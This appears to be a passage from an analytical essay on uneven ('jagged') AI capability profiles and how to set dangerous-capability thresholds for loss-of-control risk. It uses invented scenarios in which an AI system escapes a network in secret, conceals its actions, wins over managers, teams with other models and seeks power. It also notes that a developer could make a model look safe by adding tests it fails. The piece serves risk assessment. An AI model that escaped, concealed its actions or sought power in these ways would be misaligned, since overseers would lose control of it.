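| Maximum | Highest score | 4 | Yes |
| Arithmetic mean | (4 + 4 + 0.5 + 0.5) ÷ 4 | 2.25 | Yes |
| Geometric mean | (4 × 4 × 0.5 × 0.5)^(1/4) | 1.41 | Yes |
| Harmonic mean | 4 ÷ (1/4 + 1/4 + 1/0.5 + 1/0.5) | 0.89 | No |
| Minimum | Lowest score | 0.5 | No |

The same system is above the threshold under three rules and below it under two. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) places the last four rules on one scale by how much they let strengths make up for weaknesses. Under the arithmetic mean, a gain in one skill fully offsets an equal loss in another, while under the minimum rule, strengths cannot make up for a weakness at all.

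In *Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks*, Prunty, Tešić and colleagues (2026) use the same scale to match AI systems with jobs. They recommend a rule near the maximum end when a strength can compensate for weaknesses, and one near the minimum end when a job requires every skill. For instance, someone who tends to forget appointments can get by with careful planning, but excellent spatial reasoning will not let someone drive a car if they have never learned to operate it.

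Power-seeking includes tasks that require only one of several skills and tasks that require all of them. A system that needs money could steal it, earn it or persuade someone to give it, so the maximum rule, which judges the system by its strongest relevant skill, is appropriate. To escape in secret, it would have to break out of a network, pay for computers and conceal both actions, so the minimum rule, which judges it by its weakest relevant skill, fits better.

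A longer plan may need the maximum rule within each stage and the minimum rule across stages. Suppose the invented system has to get into a company's network, improve its own software and then win the support of the company's managers. It could get in through either hacking or persuasion, so its score for that stage is the higher of those two scores, 4. It also scores 4 for improving software. Only persuasion will win over the managers, so the system scores 0.5 for that stage and therefore 0.5 for the whole plan.

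Whether a persuasion score of 0.5 is too low depends on the managers. Someone half as good as the best persuader could still be very persuasive, and managers who already like the system may need little convincing. Requiring a system to beat the best human at every stage would often demand more skill than the task needs. It would be better to estimate the skill each stage requires and compare the system with that.

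#### Problems with averages

An average can change when the assessor adds a domain, even if the system stays the same. If the invented system were tested in four more domains and scored 0.5 in each, its geometric mean would fall from 1.41 to 0.84, below the line, though it would be just as skilled at hacking. A developer could therefore make a dangerous model look safe by adding tests that it does badly on.

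Averaging also requires meaningful units for each skill. An assessor might measure hacking by the number of serious flaws found per dollar, but it is unclear what "half as good" at strategy means. Under the maximum and minimum rules, the assessor only has to judge whether each skill is above or below the threshold, not by how much.

Carlsmith's definition amounts to the maximum rule, which judges a system by its strongest domain, because outperforming the best humans on "some set of tasks" is enough. This is the right choice for a warning threshold because weaknesses elsewhere cannot hide one exceptional strength. To judge how likely a particular plan is to succeed, however, the assessor needs to know which skills can replace one another and which are all necessary.

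### Thresholds for one skill at a time

Most companies set a separate threshold for each skill. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), in an Apollo Research "playbook" on loss of control, point out that such thresholds usually leave out the risk from skills that compound. A model might have moderate levels of two skills that are much more dangerous together than either is alone.

Suppose a system can enter a protected network only if it gets a password from an employee and then exploits a flaw inside. A company might set a threshold of 50% success for each task and apply safeguards to any system that crosses either one. One system succeeds 45% of the time at each task, so it triggers no safeguards. Another persuades employees only 5% of the time but exploits the flaw 90% of the time, so it crosses the hacking threshold. If the two steps are independent, the first system gets in about 20%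 of the time (0.45 × 0.45) and the second only 4.5% of the time (0.05 × 0.90), so the system that triggers no safeguards is more than four times as likely to get in.

A company could deal with this case by testing the whole break-in, but a general rule is harder to write. Besides the disagreement over which skills loss of control requires, Stix and colleagues found no agreement on which smaller skills make up each one. Companies also measure similar skills differently, so partial progress toward one company's threshold can't be added to partial progress toward another's. In 2025, one of Anthropic's thresholds for AI research was the ability to fully automate an entry-level remote researcher's work, while one of Google DeepMind's concerned how much a model had accelerated AI development.

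Stix and colleagues therefore suggest that policymakers concentrate for now on where operators use a system, what the system can reach and what it has permission to do. But they acknowledge that a more advanced system might get around such limits, so someone still has to assess how capable it is.

A practical weakness of the minimum rule is that the least understood skill may decide the verdict. Uuk and colleagues rated the evidence from models available up to mid-2025 and judged six of their eight properties "weakly plausible". They rated situational awareness, a model's knowledge of itself and its circumstances, "weakly implausible", and the two studies of autonomous replication pointed in opposite directions. These ratings describe the quality and direction of the evidence, not how skilled the models were. An assessor who counted on poor replication skills to keep a system safe would be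 relying on one of the properties with the least settled evidence.

### How far skills rise together

If all skills rose together, an assessor could estimate a system's skill at persuasion or strategy from tests of mathematics and programming, which are much easier to run. Researchers have looked for this pattern in the scores of many models on many tests. They calculate how much of the variation between models a single underlying factor could explain, much as psychologists do with human intelligence tests.

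The results suggest that a single factor explains most of the variation in models' test scores. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) found that one factor accounted for 90% of the variation among 19 models on five tests. In a larger set of tests, every pair of scores was positively correlated, with an average correlation of 0.82. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found a share of 75% for 156 models on ten tests. *One Capability or Many?* (2026) found a share of 79.4% among frontier models alone, although one might expect these to be more specialised.

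This is good evidence that a model which does well on one standard test will probably do well on others. It is weaker evidence about how the model will do in power-granting domains, because the tests are similar to one another. The five in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* cover mathematics, programming and examination-style questions. The neuropsychological study itself warns that many popular tests measure the same underlying ability. None of these analyses shows that a model which is better at mathematics will also be better at running a business or winning over a hostile official.

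A high correlation also does not mean that a model's skills are at similar levels. If three successive models score 1, 2 and 4 at hacking and 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4 at persuasion, relative to the best humans, the two skills are perfectly correlated, but each model scores ten times as high at hacking as at persuasion.

Real models show something like this pattern. Prunty and colleagues estimated the abilities of six Google and OpenAI models from more than 19,000 test questions. All six had very similar profiles, stronger in language, factual knowledge and social understanding, and weaker in planning and in reasoning about actions and objects. Ability varied much more between skills than between models. Weak skills can still improve quickly. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the strongest model, had its largest advantage in planning.

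Some specialisation remains after accounting for a model's general capability. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) finds that one number predicts a model's scores well, but it also cites an analysis by Burnham that identified a second pattern, nicknamed "Claudiness", which is common in Anthropic's Claude family. Models with this pattern are strong at programming but poor at vision and mathematics.

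#### The general floor

Morris and colleagues suggest tracking a model's general floor, the level it reaches in every domain, as well as its peaks. They expect a higher floor to make new peaks more likely, because specialised skills build on general ones. A model with a higher floor is also more likely to have the mixture of reasoning, programming and specialist knowledge needed to plan a biological attack or a complicated break-in.

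The evidence on correlation partly supports their suggestion. If a model's general ability rises sharply, the assessor should repeat the tests in every domain, including those where earlier models did badly. But a model that is weak in some domains can still be dangerously strong in another, and even a perfect measure of its weakest abilities would not show which domain it will become strong in next.

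### What weaknesses protect against

A weakness can make a system depend on people. Morris and colleagues argue that a system with very uneven abilities may be unable to carry out a complex plan across several domains without human help, so it arguably poses less risk of loss of control than one with even abilities. Toner thinks combinations of humans and AI, which she calls centaurs, may remain important for a long time. She considers this a good sign for methods that monitor and restrict potentially untrustworthy AI systems, partly by using other AI systems.

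This protection works only if the plan requires the missing skill. Morris and colleagues give the example of a model that is very persuasive but often gets facts wrong. Those errors might not make it less persuasive, since false claims were about as persuasive as true ones in experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues. Likewise, a model that cannot count crossing lines may have no trouble breaking into a bank. Weaknesses can even add to the danger. A system with superhuman skill and little common sense might pursue a narrow objective without anticipating the consequences, a problem that Morris and colleagues associate with the golem of Jewish folklore.

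#### Peaks before a high floor

Strength in one domain can also cause trouble long before a system is good at everything. If a model suddenly became much better at finding software flaws, attackers could use it against power grids or banks before defenders had time to respond, even if the model were still poor at business strategy. Morris and colleagues also think very uneven systems could transform society well before any system reached a high level in every skill.

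A system acting alone probably needs some minimum of memory and planning to have much effect, even if its mathematical reasoning is excellent. One that was very good at hacking but forgot its goal every ten minutes would achieve little. This limit is less reassuring for misuse, because a person could keep track of the goal for the system.

#### Filling the gaps

A model can fill gaps in its abilities with tools as well as with help from people. For example, a model that is poor at arithmetic can use a calculator. Morris and colleagues mainly measure models without tools, but say that it would also be useful to measure the complete system. Measuring the complete system is clearly better for judging danger, because a model that seeks power could use its tools to do so.

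Other models can also make up for a model's weaknesses. Suppose one model scores 4 at hacking and 0.5 at persuasion, while another scores 0.5 at hacking and 2 at persuasion. If they can divide the work perfectly, the pair scores 4 and 2. They would lose some of this advantage when passing work to each other, and one might report the other. A larger obstacle is that models often share weaknesses, as the six in the study by Prunty and colleagues did. If both models plan badly, pairing them will not help much with planning.

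A gap in an AI system's abilities offers little protection if a calculator or an ordinary freelancer could fill it, but much more if every available AI model shares it and few people would willingly fill it.

#### Whether jaggedness will last

The strongest reason to expect jaggedness to fade is that a system able to automate AI research could fix its own weaknesses. Morris and colleagues acknowledge that jaggedness might only reflect the current stage of development, but they expect it to last.

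Toner does not rule out the first view, but she gives several reasons why unevenness might persist:

- Developers can train a model more efficiently on work that they can check quickly, such as mathematics and programming, than on business strategy.
- A programmer can copy a whole code base into a model. It is much harder to supply everything an experienced university administrator knows, such as which guidance is out of date and whom to call about an exception.
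- Scientists want the model to succeed, while a military opponent will do everything possible to make it fail.
- Some work is physical, and even a mainly mental job can depend on practical experience. A senior scientist can advise a colleague by video partly because of decades spent handling equipment.

If Toner is right, among the last skills to develop would be several that a system would most need to keep power, such as carrying out long strategies, dealing with institutions and overcoming opponents. Her argument applies less to hacking and AI research, where computers can check much of the work. She also emphasises that AI could be very disruptive while still jagged, and that it might eventually surpass people at most or all tasks.

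In Gans's theoretical model, progress makes AI more reliable without making it more even. He compares a model's knowledge to a bridge with short spans of 2 metres and long spans of 8 metres. The average span is 5 metres, but the long spans make up 80% of the bridge's length, so the average that someone crossing experiences is 6.8 metres (0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8). If engineers double the number of supports, the spans shrink to 1 and 4 metres, but the long spans are still four times as long as the short ones and make up 80% of the crossing.

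Gans wanted to explain why people run into surprising failures even as test scores improve, and his model does not measure any real system. But it also shows why lasting jaggedness does not necessarily keep people safe. If the bridge becomes usable once the experienced average falls below 6 metres, the extra supports have made it usable by lowering that average to 3.4 metres. Similarly, a system's persuasion could always lag far behind its hacking and still become good enough for a plan that needs both.

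### Three uneven profiles

The following profiles are invented. The scores are multiples of the best human's skill, and the threshold is 1.

| System | Hacking | AI research | Persuasion | Strategy | Over Carlsmith's threshold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hacker | 4 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | Yes |
| AI researcher | 0.3 | 4 | 0.3 | 0.3 | Yes |
| All-rounder | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 | No |

*The hacker* is over the threshold because it far exceeds the best humans in one power-granting domain. It could do enormous damage and might gain substantial power, but would probably need help to keep that power. An assessor should recommend strict limits on its network access and early access for defenders. The assessor should also test it with an ordinary general-purpose model and a few cooperative people, since an attacker would probably use it that way. If the combination can plan and carry out an entire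 operation, the hacker's low scores in the other three columns offer little protection.

*The AI researcher* calls for more caution than the hacker, the other system over the threshold, even though the hacker could do more harm today. The researcher cannot break into much or persuade many people, but it can work on its own weaknesses, so its profile could soon be out of date. If each successor were 50% better at every weak skill, scores of 0.3 would rise to 0.45, then 0.68 and then 1.01, and the third successor would surpass the best humans in every domain. Persuasion and strategy might take longer in practice.

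*The all-rounder* scores 0.95 under all five rules for combining scores, which is below the threshold. Yet it is probably more dangerous than the hacker. It has no weakness that would force it to rely on an accomplice, and no human comes close to the best in the world at all four skills. Similarly, an athlete within 5% of the world record in every event would win any decathlon without holding a record.

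This is a problem for Carlsmith's definition, because he meant it to err on the side of including too much. Its defenders could reply that a set of tasks can include work that combines several skills, such as planning a break-in, deceiving the staff and exploiting the stolen information. The all-rounder would probably do such work better than any individual. Many copies working together might also outperform the best human teams, and Carlsmith allows an assessor to count them as one system.

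The reply succeeds if we compare the all-rounder with individual people. A team of the best hacker, persuader and strategist would be slightly better than one copy of the all-rounder at each part of the work, though the people would have to coordinate and might be slower. Whether the definition covers the all-rounder therefore depends on whether it compares systems with individuals or with teams. In either case, an assessor who only tests each domain separately will miss the all-rounder. The simplest remedy is to add some long tasks that require several skills, and to investigate any system that comes close to the best humans in every domain.

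### Whether gradual progress can cross the line suddenly

Every crossing is sudden in the sense that a system whose score rises from 0.99 to 1.01 goes from below the threshold to above it, even though it is barely more dangerous. A small improvement in skill could also greatly increase what a system can achieve, which matters more.

*Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, from the website for a book arguing that superintelligent AI would kill everyone, illustrates critical thresholds with a nuclear chain reaction. The reaction dies out if each neutron released leads on average to slightly less than one more, but grows rapidly if it leads to slightly more than one. A little more uranium can make the difference, even though the underlying process is the same.

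The website also compares humans with chimpanzees. Human brains have much the same parts as chimpanzee brains and gradually evolved to be three or four times as large, yet only humans have been to the Moon. This difference may have depended on several abilities that each had to be good enough before the combination worked. AI might similarly improve in many ways with little practical effect until developers fixed one remaining deficit, such as poor long-term memory.

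The comparison shows that such a jump is possible, but it is a single case with several possible explanations. Grace's argument about accumulated knowledge suggests that much of human power comes from culture, which took hundreds of generations to build. AI systems learn from human culture from the start, so they have already had some of its benefit. *If Anyone Builds It* concedes that, for this reason, language and science need not be critical thresholds for AI. It also says that nobody knows where any such thresholds are, and that its main argument does not depend on a sudden jump.

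There is a simpler mechanism that does not require any new kind of intelligence. Suppose a plan has 20 steps that must all succeed, and a system's success rate at each step rises by six percentage points a year:

| Year | Success at each step | Success of the whole plan |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 1% |
| 2 | 86% | 5% |
| 3 | 92% | 19% |
| 4 | 98% | 67% |

The system improves by the same amount each year, but most of the gain in the plan's success comes in the last year. Observers who tracked only whether the whole plan worked would see it fail almost every time for three years and then usually succeed. They could have predicted the change by measuring the individual steps. Real steps differ in difficulty, and a system can sometimes recover from a mistake, which would make the change more gradual.

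An uneven profile can produce a similar jump. Suppose a plan requires both hacking and concealment, and a system succeeds at hacking 50% of the time and at concealment 5% of the time. If its hacking improves to 95%, its chance of completing the plan rises only from 2.5% to about 5%. If its concealment then improves to 60%, the chance rises to 57%. The improvement in hacking adds little at first, but it nearly doubles the gain from the later improvement in concealment.

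Jaggedness can give people either more warning or less. Under Carlsmith's maximum rule it gives more, because a system's best skill crosses the threshold while the others are still behind, which gives people time to study the system. If a plan needs every skill, the system can't carry it out until its weakest skill catches up, and that delay can make people overconfident. The longer one weakness holds a system back, the stronger its other skills may be when that weakness disappears.

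New models are also released at intervals. GPT-5.6 Sol may have been close to solving the Zero Energy hacking test that GPT-6 Astra solved, but a test that records only complete success would not show this. To get earlier warning, testers could record how far each model gets, identify the missing skill that stops it, and test each new version for that skill before giving it access to anything it could misuse.
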